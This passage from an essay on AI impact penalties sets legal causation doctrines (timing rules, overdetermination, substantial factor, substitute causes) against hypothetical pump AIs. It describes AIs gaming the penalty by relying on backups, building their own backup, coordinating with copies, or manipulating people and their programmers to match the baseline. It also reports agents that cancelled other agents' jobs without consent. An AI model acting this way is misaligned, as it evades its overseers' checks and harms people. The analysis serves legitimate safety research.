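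Designers could add a detail to the list, such as how much water has passed through this system's own pump. That figure would be 100 in the actual world and 0 in the baseline, whatever the backup did. But the system might get rid of the water by digging a channel instead, and the designers would then need to measure that too. They would be back to listing the ways an AI might do damage, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

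### Bringing the harm forward

A smaller fix adds only the time of the harm. Ann's fire is a cause because it destroyed the house half an hour sooner than Ben's would have. Ben's is not, since it did not make anything happen sooner. Courts that use this rule say a cause must accelerate its effect.

In *Oxendine v. State* (1987), the Supreme Court of Delaware applied the rule to the death of a six-year-old boy. His father's girlfriend, Leotha Tyree, pushed him into a bathtub, which tore his intestines and led to peritonitis, a dangerous inflammation of the abdomen. His father, Jeffrey Oxendine, beat him the next morning, and the boy died later that day. A jury convicted both adults of manslaughter.

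The judges treated Tyree's injury as lethal and Oxendine's as nonlethal. They asked whether, without the second injury, the boy would have died when he died. It wasn't enough that the beating might have aggravated the first injury, since a blow can increase a victim's pain without shortening his life. The prosecutor asked one of the State's medical examiners whether the second injury had hastened the death, and the examiner said he did not know. Another doctor, whom Tyree called, later testified that a second blow would shorten the life of a child in that condition, but the court held that this came too late because the State had already finished presenting its main case. It replaced Oxendine's manslaughter conviction with one for second-degree assault.

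So the timing rule can require evidence that doctors can't give, even about a death they have examined closely. It also has trouble with some cases where nobody disputes the facts. In what philosophers call trumping preemption, one cause overrides another without acting any sooner. If a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, the soldiers obey the major, who has the higher rank. But without the major, they would have advanced at the same moment on the sergeant's order, so the major's order didn't make them advance any sooner.

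In the desert, the poison did not hasten the traveller's death, and the hole delayed it by two days. Neither enemy therefore counts as a cause under the timing rule, just as under the ordinary but-for test. The rule also has trouble with missed deadlines. Fumerton and Kress discuss a ship that could not reach port on time because a collapsed bridge blocked the river. Another bridge had collapsed further up, so the ship would have been late anyway. Wright counts only the first collapse as a cause, because the ship never got as far as the second. The timing rule does not count even the first, because it did not make the ship miss its deadline any earlier.

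Fumerton and Kress give another example, which matters more for AI because it separates looking back from looking ahead. A man plants a bomb that will go off when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years, but it happens to decay after five minutes, and the bomb destroys a house. A neighbour had planted an ordinary bomb that would have destroyed the house ten minutes later. Looking back, the timing rule gives the sensible answer, since the first bomb destroyed the house ten minutes early. But before the event, if the trigger was a single atom, its chance of decaying within those fifteen minutes was only about one in fifty million. An AI in the bomber's position, estimating its impact in advance, would have expected to make practically no difference.

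Even when the timing rule identifies a cause, someone has to decide how much of the harm to attribute to it. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, imagines a fire that burns down a house and kills its owner three days before another fire would have done the same. Both people who started the fires can deny causing the loss of the owner's earnings after those three days. The first can argue that the owner would have been dead by then anyway, and the second that the owner was already dead. Fischer calls such cases extremely difficult and sets them aside.

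A criminal court can often avoid Fischer's question. Under the Delaware rule, a person who makes a victim die sooner has caused the death, whether the victim lost ten years or an hour. An impact penalty is an amount, so its designers need to answer the question.

### Two systems that excuse each other

AI researchers call this the backup AGI problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice the problem. Two AIs have the same task and normally share the work, but if either one stops, the other will do all of it. Each AI works out what would happen if it did nothing, and finds that the other would do almost exactly the same work in its place. Each therefore calculates that it has almost no impact, although together they may be changing the world enormously.

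With no backup, the pump system scores −90 for draining the pond. Suppose the company installs a backup pump that will drain the pond if the system never comes on. The baseline then contains an empty pond, so R falls from 100 to 0 and the system scores +10 for draining the pond. The system therefore drains it, and the backup never runs.

The backup doesn't have to be very reliable either. If it would work with probability p, the expected amount of water in the baseline is 100(1 − p), which is also the penalty for draining. The reward of 10 outweighs this penalty whenever p is above 0.9. With a backup that works 95% of the time, the penalty is 5 and the total is +5. Since the AI estimates p itself, a small error in that estimate can determine whether it drains the pond.

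When two systems back each other up, the excuse becomes circular, because each may drain the pond on the grounds that the other would have. If neither would drain it in the other's absence, each system's baseline contains 100 units of water, so draining the pond incurs a penalty of 100 and both leave it alone. The formula is consistent with both outcomes and does not favour the safer one.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that several low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and they suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. In the pond example, the system would calculate as though the backup were off, so the pond would again hold 100 units in its baseline and the system would not drain it. They describe the indifference as a patch for a particular problem, and they point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections,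 which may be before it is safe.

An example elsewhere in their paper suggests an objection. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and someone needs to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss without the other coordinate, so supplying a correct one has little impact. Both AIs supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

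Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get a large, useful effect from low-impact AIs, but it could also produce a harmful one. Suppose the pond drains only if two gates are open, and a different system controls each gate. If each system assumes that the other is off, it can open its own gate without penalty, and the pond empties. Ignoring the other AI solves the backup problem but creates this new one, which the ordinary but-for test would have caught because neither gate drains the pond without the other.

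The assumption is also hard to maintain if the AIs can observe each other. An AI that can hear the backup running would have to invent some other explanation for the noise, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the behaviour of such AIs to become undefined. *High impact from low impact continued* adds that an AI in Alice's position could build a robot that supplies the right coordinates if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice's penalty requires the robot to be safe only if Bob is off, so it doesn't restrict what the robot does in the actual situation, where Bob is on.

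### Charging by the day

Designers could adapt the timing rule by comparing the two worlds every day and adding up the differences. Suppose the system empties the pond today and the backup would have emptied it tomorrow. The empty pond is 100 units short each day, or 36,500 unit-days over 365 days. In the baseline, the pond would have been full for one day and empty for the other 364, so the system is responsible for only 100 of those unit-days. If a whole year without the water lowers the score by 100, as in the original example, one day lowers it by about 0.27, and the system drains the pond for a net score of 9.73.

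A higher penalty rate would stop it. Above 0.1 per unit-day, the penalty for a one-day head start exceeds the reward of 10. But even at 0.1, a harmless job that uses one unit of water for a year would incur a penalty of 36.5, so the system would refuse almost any job with lasting effects. If the backup were only an hour behind, the rate would have to be 24 times as high, and one program can often take over from another within seconds, which would require a higher rate still.

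Following the Delaware rule would mean penalizing the AI for the entire loss whenever it brings the loss forward at all. The penalty for its one-day head start would then be 100, so the system would leave the pond alone. It would also receive the full penalty for opening a sluice one minute before the keeper was going to, which seems excessive but may be worth accepting for safety.

Neither version works if the system waits and empties the pond tomorrow, exactly when the backup would have. Nothing happens sooner than it otherwise would, so the penalty is zero. The same problem arises without a separate backup, because designers whose AI fails to turn on will probably try again. They could agree to wait three months before the next attempt, so that the baseline contains a long period without the AI. But an AI that expects a copy of itself to start in three months could prepare something destructive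 for the fourth month. If it expects the copy to do the same, the baseline includes the destruction and the AI incurs no penalty for it.

### Could an AI build its own backup?

If a backup lowers the penalty, an AI that plans ahead has a reason to build one. People might not object, since spare equipment is normal engineering. Suppose the pump system's first job is to make the company's pumping more reliable. It installs a second pump that runs a copy of its software and will take over if the original system fails. A month later, the company offers the original system the usual 10 for draining the pond.

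The trick fails with a true absence baseline. If nobody had ever switched the system on, it would not have built the second pump, and the pond would still hold 100 units. Draining it therefore incurs a penalty of 100, for a total of −90. Persuading the company to buy a backup would not help the system either, because nobody would have given that advice in the baseline. Similarly, if a killer hires the second gunman on the roof, the victim still dies when only the killer's shot is removed, but survives when the hiring is removed too. But the absence baseline does not protect against a backup that the company would have bought anyway.

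The trick works if the baseline restarts at each task. When the system considers draining the pond, the baseline is a world in which it stops acting at the start of that job. The second pump is already there and would drain the pond anyway, so the penalty is zero. A stepwise baseline has the same gap, because it keeps everything the AI did before its latest action. The second pump may have incurred a penalty during the first job, but a small one, because a spare pump that hasn't drained anything changes the world very little. If that penalty was 2, the system incurred it once and avoided a penalty of 100 on this pond, and perhaps further penalties on other ponds later.

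Designers could make the penalty for the first job include its effects on later jobs. The system would then have to count what the second pump would allow it to do. But it would also have a reason to manage its impact across all its future work. It could steer the company towards jobs with smaller effects, or even try to control the weather so that its later actions would disturb the weather less.

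## Overdetermination: when several systems are each enough

Ann's fire reached the farmhouse half an hour before Ben's, so people could tell whose fire had burned it down. If the fires had merged in a field and arrived together, nobody could have told. Either fire would have been enough on its own, so neither would be a but-for cause. The timing rule wouldn't help, because the house would have burned at the same moment if there had been only one fire.

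*Doull v. Foster* (Kafker, 2021) cites *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota decision, for the classic version of this case. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided a similar case in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (Owen, 1927). Sparks from a locomotive had started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, and another fire, of unknown origin, was burning to the northwest. The two fires joined 940 feet north of the property and destroyed it, though either alone would have done so. The railway had to pay for the whole loss.

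Owen gave two reasons. Nobody could separate the damage done by one fire from the damage done by the other. And if each wrongdoer could use the other's fire as a defence, both would escape liability, and the person whose property burned would bear the loss. These are good reasons for making the railway pay, but they don't explain what makes its fire a cause.

An earlier Wisconsin decision, from 1898, had held a railway not liable on very similar facts because nobody had identified who started the other fire. Owen declined to follow it. He required the railway in his case to prove any claim that the other fire was natural or so large that it had engulfed the railway's own.

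### "Substantial factor"

The American Law Institute tried to supply the missing test in its first two Restatements of Torts. Under this test, the question is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, rather than whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. Each of two merging fires can be a substantial factor even though neither was necessary.

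The substantial-factor test gives little help here, because a judge has to decide whether both fires burned the house before calling them both substantial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test copes with merging fires mostly because it is too vague to get into difficulty. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the torts scholar Dobbs, who called it "not so much a test as an incantation".

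In *Doull*, a medical case, Laura Doull died at 43 of a rare disease that followed blood clots in her lungs. The jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose the clots, but that this failure had not caused her death. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already well established by then. Her family argued that, because there were several possible causes, the judge should have told the jury to consider whether the negligence was a substantial factor in her death, not whether it was a but-for cause.

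The Massachusetts judges disagreed and dropped the phrase from most negligence cases, though they left it in place for cases involving asbestos and toxic substances. Kafker thought the word "substantial" could mislead jurors into thinking that a cause has to be important, when even a minor but-for cause is still a cause. He also thought jurors who hear about serious carelessness could call it substantial without asking whether it made any difference.

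In the rare case with several sufficient causes, Massachusetts judges now describe the twin fires to the jury and explain that a defendant whose act was fully capable of causing the harm should not escape liability because another sufficient cause was also operating. *Premises Liability* (2024), part of the state's model instructions, puts this explanation in a supplement, separate from the ordinary instruction on multiple causes. The explanation is more useful than the word "substantial" because it gives jurors something specific to look for, but it only covers causes that were each enough to produce the harm.

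### The heroin in *Burrage*

The overdose in *Burrage* was harder, because nobody could show that the heroin was either necessary for the death or enough to cause it. On 14 April 2010, Joshua Banka smoked marijuana, stole oxycodone pills from a former roommate and injected them. He then bought a gram of heroin from Burrage, injected some immediately and took more after midnight. His wife saw him preparing another batch shortly before she went to sleep at about 5 a.m., and she found him dead a few hours later.

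Eugene Schwilke, a forensic toxicologist, found traces of heroin, codeine, oxycodone and two sedatives in Banka's body. Only morphine, which the body makes from heroin, was above the level expected from normal medical use. Schwilke called the heroin a contributing factor because it had combined with the other drugs to slow Banka's breathing, but he could not say whether Banka would have lived without it. Jerri McLemore, a state medical examiner, could not say either, though she thought death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin.

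The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough. They convicted Burrage, who received twenty years. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this part of the conviction because the prosecution conceded that it had no evidence Banka would have survived without the heroin.

The government had argued that a drug need not be necessary or sufficient if it contributed to a mixture that was itself a but-for cause of the death. It pointed out that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. The justices asked whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. The government's lawyers insisted that some contributions were too small to count, but could not say where the line was.

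The decision leaves open what happens if the drug would have killed the victim by itself. Suppose two dealers each sell someone half of a lethal dose, and he takes both halves. Each sale is a but-for cause of his death, so both dealers face the twenty-year minimum. If each had sold him a whole lethal dose, neither sale would be a but-for cause, so on a strict reading both dealers would avoid the minimum even though they sold more. The justices acknowledged that courts generally convict both attackers when one fatally stabs a victim and the other fatally shoots him at the same moment. They neither accepted nor rejected that rule, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

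### A lesser wound, and a very small share

Sometimes one cause is enough to produce a harm and a smaller cause operates beside it. If one attacker stabs a victim mortally while another inflicts a lesser wound, the mortal wound is a but-for cause of death and the lesser wound is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts consistently hold the first attacker responsible for the death but disagree about the second. It cites *People v. Lewis*, an 1899 California case, as authority for treating the lesser wound as a cause.

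According to Quimbee's *People v. Lewis*, a summary for law students, Lewis shot his brother-in-law, Farrell, in the abdomen after an argument. Farrell then cut his own throat and died almost at once. Medical experts testified that the gunshot would also have killed him, in about an hour. Temple's opinion on Lewis's second appeal, *People v. Lewis*, records that a jury convicted Lewis of manslaughter.

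If Farrell was losing blood from both wounds when he died, the bullet contributed to his death. If the cut killed him before the bullet wound could contribute, the shot resembles Ben's late fire. If he cut his throat because Lewis had shot him, the shot is an ordinary but-for cause.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Paroline v. United States* three months after *Burrage*. Paroline had possessed images of a child's abuse that thousands of other people had also seen, and the victim asked him to pay for the whole loss to which they had all contributed. That loss would have been about the same without him. In a passage that Kafker quotes, the Court accepted that conduct neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome "cannot in a strict sense be said to have caused" it. But the Court also thought that the law sometimes needs a less demanding standard, and it decided that Paroline should pay an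 amount that reflected his relative part in the loss.

### Twenty people and a bus

The UK Supreme Court went further in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a dispute over insurance for businesses that lost money when the government imposed Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020. Many had policies covering losses that resulted from a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the local cases had not caused the losses, because the government would have imposed the same restrictions even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of a given business.

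The insurers were probably right about what the government would have done. But the judges noted in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, 2021) that about twenty such circles would cover nearly all of England. One could take each circle in turn, find that its cases made no difference, and conclude that no cases had caused the restrictions.

The judges adapted an example from Jane Stapleton in which twenty people push a bus off a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's push destroyed the bus. Stapleton also describes company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. The judges held that every case of Covid-19 up to the date of a government measure was an equal cause of that measure, so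 a business needed only one case within its circle.

One insurer suggested weighing the local cases against all the others, which would have made the local cases negligible. The British judges asked whether 40%, 30% or some other share would then be enough, and rejected the idea as unworkable. The American justices raised much the same difficulty in *Burrage*, although their decision rested on the ordinary meaning of "results from". The American justices refused to count mere contributions, while the British judges counted all of them without setting a minimum share.

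The type of case explains much of the difference. *Burrage* concerned a criminal penalty, and criminal laws have to be clear to the people subject to them. The British judges were interpreting insurance contracts, and they thought no sensible business would have bought disease cover that failed whenever a disease spread widely. They also rejected Richard Wright's view that causation is purely a question of fact. Wright had argued that if a million people each add a teaspoonful of water to a flood, every teaspoonful contributes, regardless of who ought to pay. The judges thought that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. So a court can recognise close to a million causes of one loss, but the decision doesn't commit English judges to doing so in a criminal trial.

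### A hotel in a ruined city

To reach this result, the judges had to overrule *Orient-Express Hotels v Assicurazioni Generali* (2010). Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged a New Orleans hotel in 2005, and it stayed closed through September and October. The owner was insured against business lost because of damage to the hotel, and the policy measured that loss against what the hotel would have earned "but for" the damage.

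The hurricanes had also devastated the surrounding city, and the authorities had ordered everyone to leave. The insurer argued that the damage to the hotel had cost the owner very little, because even an undamaged hotel would have earned very little in an evacuated city. The arbitrators agreed, as did the judge on appeal. If the storms had hit only the hotel, the owner would have recovered much more.

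By 2021, one of those arbitrators, George Leggatt, and the appeal judge, Nicholas Hamblen, were on the Supreme Court. They wrote the main judgment in the Covid-19 case and concluded that they had both been wrong. The damage to the hotel and the damage to the city were each enough to stop the business, so each was a cause of the loss. They also said that an estimate of what the hotel would have earned should assume a city without the hurricanes, rather than an intact hotel in a ruined city. The hurricanes' other effects should not reduce the payment.

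### Pumps that all run at once

Suppose a company switches on four pump systems at the same pond. Each could drain all 100 units alone in the time available, and each earns the usual 10 for taking part. All four run, and each removes 25 units. If any one had been absent, the other three would still have emptied the pond, so the pond is empty in each system's baseline. Each system therefore gets a penalty of 0 and scores +10, even though the pond loses all 100 units, and adding more systems would not change this.

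The pumps need not be this powerful for the penalty to fail. If each can remove only 30 units, any three would leave 10 behind, so each penalty is 10, which exactly cancels the reward. Above 30, all four run. If each can remove only 25, all four are necessary, so each penalty is 25 and none of them runs. Spare capacity, which engineers usually consider prudent, therefore defeats the penalty.

The problem is smaller when one pump is much weaker than the other. If one pump can drain the pond and the other can remove only 5 units, the large pump's penalty is at least 95, so it stays off. The small pump might avoid a penalty if the calculation assumes the large one will run, but with the large one off, the pond can lose at most 5 units.

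Many small pumps can also empty a pond without any overdetermination. If twenty pumps each remove 5 units, each is a but-for cause of losing 5 units. Each pump has a penalty of 5 and a reward of 10, so it runs. But the penalties add up to 100, so the designers can prevent this by dividing a single reward of 10 among the pumps. Each pump then gets 0.5, which is less than its penalty, so it doesn't run. Dividing the reward doesn't stop the four powerful pumps, because their penalty is 0 and even a reward of 0.01 exceeds it.

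The way designers measure impact can hide small contributions. Armstrong and Levinstein would sort continuous measurements into bins. If their list gives the pond's level to the nearest unit and 1,000 systems each take a tenth of a unit, removing any one system would raise the level from 0 to 0.1, which still rounds to 0. They also consider treating an effect as small if nobody could detect it later, as with a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace. That test seems reasonable for one such person, but it would also count most of the coal fires that together caused London's fogs as small effects, because a historian could now identify hardly any of them.

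### How sure must each pump be of the others?

Each system has to estimate whether the others will run. Suppose there are n pumps, each able to drain the pond alone, and a system assigns probability q to each of the others running, independently. In that system's baseline, the pond stays full only if all the others stay off, so the expected penalty for draining it is 100(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

With one other pump, the system gains from draining the pond only if q is above 0.9, the same threshold as with a single backup. With four others, q need only be above about 0.44. With 45 others, the system drains the pond if it thinks each of them has only a 5% chance of running. If all 46 systems reason this way, all of them run, so the 5% estimate was far too low.

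The calculation changes for copies of one program because they tend to make the same choice. If 45 copies have a 5% chance of all running and otherwise all stay off, the expected penalty is 95, and the system leaves the pond alone. The copies are then safer as long as they expect each other to stay off, but once they expect each other to run, they will probably all run.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) indicates how much small differences between agents matter. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests so that as many as possible of eight jobs got done. Groups using one of the models, Sol, completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents also saw the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number. The overall share of requests for one of the options hardly changed, so the different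 numbers presumably helped agents within a group make different choices.

Kafker, following the latest Restatement, describes cases with several sufficient causes as exceedingly rare. That is plausible for fires and gunmen, but much less so for software that a company can copy at will and that would be penalized less whenever another copy was doing the same thing.

### What the legal repairs would do

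Under the rule in *Kingston*, each of the four powerful pumps would face a penalty for the entire loss, because each was enough to cause it. Each would score −90 and stay off. Owen's worry that two wrongdoers would both escape by blaming each other applies well here, perhaps better than it did to the railway. The railway did not start its fire on the grounds that another one was burning, but an AI that calculates its penalty in advance might choose to act because another system is acting too.

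The total penalty would be 400 for a loss of 100, which could stop worthwhile work. Suppose four cleaning robots share a job that uses 4 units of pond water, any one of them alone would have used the same amount, and each robot earns 3. The job earns 12 in total for a loss of 4, but each robot would refuse it because the full penalty of 4 is more than the 3 it earns.

The reasoning that overturned *Orient-Express* suggests a different fix. If one order from the company started all four pumps, the baseline should be a world without that order, where the pond is full, just as the hotel's earnings should be estimated for a world without the hurricanes. Removing the order resembles removing every copy of a model, but it would also cover four different programs the company bought from different suppliers.

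It would not cover two rival companies that happened to drain the same pond, since their pumps have separate origins, like the fires in *Kingston*. One could look further back for a shared origin. Perhaps both companies licensed the same software, or a dry summer made both want the water. But someone would have to decide how far back to go, and removing the dry summer would also remove changes to the pond that had nothing to do with either company.

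### The bus defeats the patch

Armstrong and Levinstein's patch makes each AI calculate as though the others were off. This works for the four powerful pumps. The pond is full in each pump's baseline, so each pump leaves it alone. The patch fails when the systems depend on each other, like the two AIs that aim the asteroid laser.

Stapleton's bus example is a problem with or without the patch. Suppose five machines together push open a pond's heavy sluice gate, and 100 units of water run out. Each machine's penalty depends on how many machines were needed to open the gate.

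| Machines needed to open the gate | Penalty if the baseline removes only this machine | Penalty if this machine assumes the others are off |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |

If three machines were needed, the other four would have opened the gate without this one, and this one could not have opened it alone. Designers could calculate both penalties and use the larger, which would fix the top and bottom rows but leave the middle row at 0. To penalize the machine in that case, they would have to compare the actual world with one in which several machines are missing together.

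Uncertainty about how many pushes are needed gives the machines some reason for restraint. If a machine thinks the number is equally likely to be anything from one to five, and expects the others to push, its own push has a one-in-five chance of being decisive. Its expected penalty is 20, so it refuses a reward of 10. With twenty machines and the same kind of uncertainty, the expected penalty is 5, and they all push. A more capable machine would be better at working out how many pushes were needed, so it would lose even this restraint.

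### The Wonderful Life reward

More than a decade before Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, researchers working on teams of cooperating agents were subtracting the result in a world without the agent, but they did so to credit agents for useful work. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer explain their method in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* and named it after *It's a Wonderful Life*, the Frank Capra film in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

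In its simplest form, the agent's reward is

W = G(z) − G(z₀)

Here z is the history of the whole system, G(z) is the group's score, and z₀ is the same history with the agent's own part set to zero. The agent cannot change G(z₀), so it can raise its own reward only by raising G(z). *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* contains a theorem of this kind, for a version of the reward that sets everything the agent affects to zero.

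Wolpert and Tumer describe this removal as purely fictional, because it ignores how the rest of the system would have reacted. In the film, by contrast, the town does react and becomes a much worse place. The method therefore handles backups better than an absence baseline does, provided the group's score depends directly on which pumps ran. A backup pump that stayed off in the actual history also stays off in the fictional one, so it doesn't change the result for the pump that emptied the pond. But when four powerful pumps all run, each gets a reward of 0, because setting one to zero leaves the other three running.

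Giving a redundant agent a reward of 0 helps when the work is useful. If four lifeguards are watching the same swimmer, any one of them would do more good by watching someone else. When the agents are causing harm, though, a redundant agent gains nothing by stopping. The theorem ensures that no pump can raise its own reward by lowering the group's score, but the pumps can still remain in a bad situation that none of them can improve alone.

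Small incentives can then decide what happens. If running a pump reduces the group's reward by 1 for fuel, each pump does better by stopping, whatever the others do, and the pond stays full. If each pump instead earns a reward of 1 for running, all four keep running. An impact penalty always comes with this second kind of incentive, because it is subtracted from a reward for doing the task.

Later work on side effects has started from the group's harm instead of the individual's. The warehouse robots in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) do little or no harm alone but cause damage together. They first receive a joint penalty, which a program then divides by comparing counterfactual scenarios to work out each robot's share of the blame. Because these robots do little harm alone, they are more like the machines at the two-machine gate than the powerful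 pumps. Still, measuring the joint harm first at least keeps the total penalty from vanishing before it is divided.

### Agents that share a budget

Several agents now commonly use the same resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. They measured the group's performance, not its side effects, so their results bear on impact penalties only indirectly.

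In one of the four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared overnight computing budget that was too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the agents were not all grabbing as much as they could. The larger teams' lower scores were strongly associated with spending on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent was taking responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size.

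Suppose the designers had added a penalty for using up the budget. Because the users wanted more computing than was available, the budget would often have run out even with one agent missing, so that agent's penalty would have been close to 0. The coordinator's penalty would not have been reduced in this way, because removing the coordinator would have removed all the jobs at once.

Designers could hold every agent in a team responsible for the whole budget, but each agent would then have a reason to stop the others from using it. Some current models already interfere with each other without that incentive. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the group's score might miss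 the interference.

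## Substitutes: what fills the gap the AI leaves

The four pumps at the pond are all already running when we imagine removing one. Removing an AI can also create new substitutes, because the people who wanted the work done will look for another way to do it. They may switch the AI back on, hire people, or buy a rival's system.

Whatever would fill the gap left by the AI is a substitute cause, like a second gunman who fires only if his partner misses. Unlike the second gunman, though, these substitutes are often unplanned. To predict them, the AI has to predict how people would react if it failed to start.

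Suppose the pump system fails to start. There is an 85% chance that the company switches it on again and it drains the pond, a 10% chance that the company hires a contractor who removes 60 of the 100 units of water, and a 5% chance that the company gives up. On average, the baseline contains 9 units, with 4 from the chance of the contractor and 5 from the chance of giving up. Draining the pond brings a penalty of 9 and a reward of 10, so the system drains it. The penalty is low mostly because the baseline includes the 85% chance that the same system would have drained the pond on the second try.

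### A switch that can fail in two places

The baseline in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper depends on a puff of unstable gas blocking the signal that turns the AI on, which almost never happens. Suppose the chance is one in a million. People who find the AI switched off might decide that their whole understanding of the world is wrong, since they have just seen something nearly impossible, and start behaving strangely. Or they might feel embarrassed and turn it on again. Neither reaction gives a good picture of the world without the AI.

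Armstrong's remedy is to put a much less reliable part in front of the gas, such as a cheap relay that fails 1% of the time. If the relay works, the signal goes on to the gas, which still blocks it one time in a million. People must be unable to tell which part failed. The AI doesn't have to be fooled, and its baseline is still the world in which the gas blocked the signal.

People who see that the AI has not started can work out how likely it is that the relay failed:

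P(relay failed | AI did not start) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9999

The 0.99 is there because the signal reaches the gas only if the relay works. So people will blame the relay, and they will be right in about 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In the AI's baseline they are wrong, but they still respond as they would to an ordinary relay failure.

This deals well with the first worry, because people would put a 1% failure down to bad luck rather than doubt physics. It helps with the second because people will plan for something that happens one time in a hundred. They can take out insurance, or promise in advance to wait before trying again. The relay may also make the baseline easier to estimate, because a company that starts 300 systems a year would see about three relay failures, and the AI could learn from what people did each time.

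But keeping the promise is expensive, because the relay really does fail 1% of the time and the operators then have to go without the AI. If an undrained pond costs the company $200,000, the average cost is $2,000 per start. The method is also no use if a failed start would itself be very dangerous, since it makes failed starts about 10,000 times as common. And if people will eventually try again, the AI may still count on that later attempt. Armstrong and Levinstein think preventing this would take a separate method.

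Armstrong's switch doesn't rule out other substitutes. In the pond example, if the company has promised not to try again, it is twice as likely to use the contractor as to give up. The baseline then holds 60 units on average, so draining the pond scores −50 and the system leaves the pond alone. This is an improvement, but it assumes that the relay doesn't change the company's preparations.

Armstrong wanted the people in the baseline to behave sensibly, but sensible people arrange substitutes. Suppose a rival offers to keep its own pump system on standby for $1,000 per start. If the gas is the only risk, protection against a $200,000 loss is worth 20 cents, so nobody would buy it. With the relay in place, the protection is worth $2,000, so a sensible company buys it. The rival's system would drain the pond, so the pond is empty in the baseline and the original system scores +10 for draining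 it.

### Making people act as if the AI were absent

Substitutes can also make the penalty too strict. The pond example doesn't show this because it counts only lost water, whereas the R in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula counts differences in either direction and so penalizes extra water as much as lost water.

Suppose the company would certainly hire the contractor if the system failed to start. The contractor would take 60 units, so the baseline pond holds 40. With the system running, the company doesn't need him. If the system leaves the pond alone, the pond holds 60 units more than in the baseline, and the system scores −60. If it drains the pond completely, it earns 10 but ends up 40 units away from the baseline, for a total of −30. Its best choice is to pump out exactly 60 units, for a score of 0. The system would then do the same damage the contractor would have done, even though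 nobody else would have drained the pond while the system was running.

It could get the same score by persuading the company to hire the contractor after all. An AI has a similar reason to reverse anything else that people do differently because of it, and the more they rely on it, the more there is to reverse. If an office would have hired three clerks without its AI, the three missing jobs count as an impact, and the AI can reduce its penalty by persuading the manager to hire them. A very capable AI might even alter its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done without it.

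Designers could count only harmful changes, which would remove the reason to empty the pond. But someone would have to decide which changes are harmful, and the contractor's lost fee might well be one of them.

The designers could instead remove the AI from the imagined world and leave everyone else's behaviour as it really was, as Wolpert and Tumer do in their reward for teams. The company would then have neither the system nor the contractor, and the pond would hold 100 units. The penalty would be 100 for draining it and zero for leaving it alone, as the designers intended. This works badly for an AI that people depend on. If an AI runs a hospital's oxygen supply, and the nurses in the imagined world carry on as though it were still running, patients die in that world. Keeping those patients alive would then count as an enormous impact.

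### The falling boy and the twice-injured leg

A defendant can also argue that something else was about to cause the same damage. Whether judges accept this argument depends largely on what that other cause was.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932) concerns a boy who was already losing his balance when he died. For years, boys in Berlin, New Hampshire, had climbed the girders of a public bridge, about nineteen feet above its floor, and sometimes dived from them into the river. An electricity company's wires ran close by, insulated against the weather but not against touch. They normally carried no current in the daytime. A fourteen-year-old sitting on a girder leaned over, began to fall and grabbed a wire to save himself. The wire was live, and the shock killed him.

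The judges held that the company could owe a duty of care even to boys who had no right to be on the girders, because it had reason to know that they played there. As Wright (2003) explains in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, they also said that the company would not be liable for the boy's death if the fall would have killed him anyway. If the fall would have left him badly injured, the company would owe only the value of his life in that condition.

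Nobody doubted that the electric shock had killed the boy. The fall affected only how much the company owed. Wright treats the boy's own carelessness like a natural danger, because people can't sue themselves.

Two English cases seem to point in opposite directions. In *Baker v Willoughby* (House of Lords, 1969), a car hit a man in 1964 and left him with a stiff ankle and lower earning capacity. In 1967, before the trial, a robber shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he owed nothing for the time after the shooting, because the stiff ankle no longer existed.

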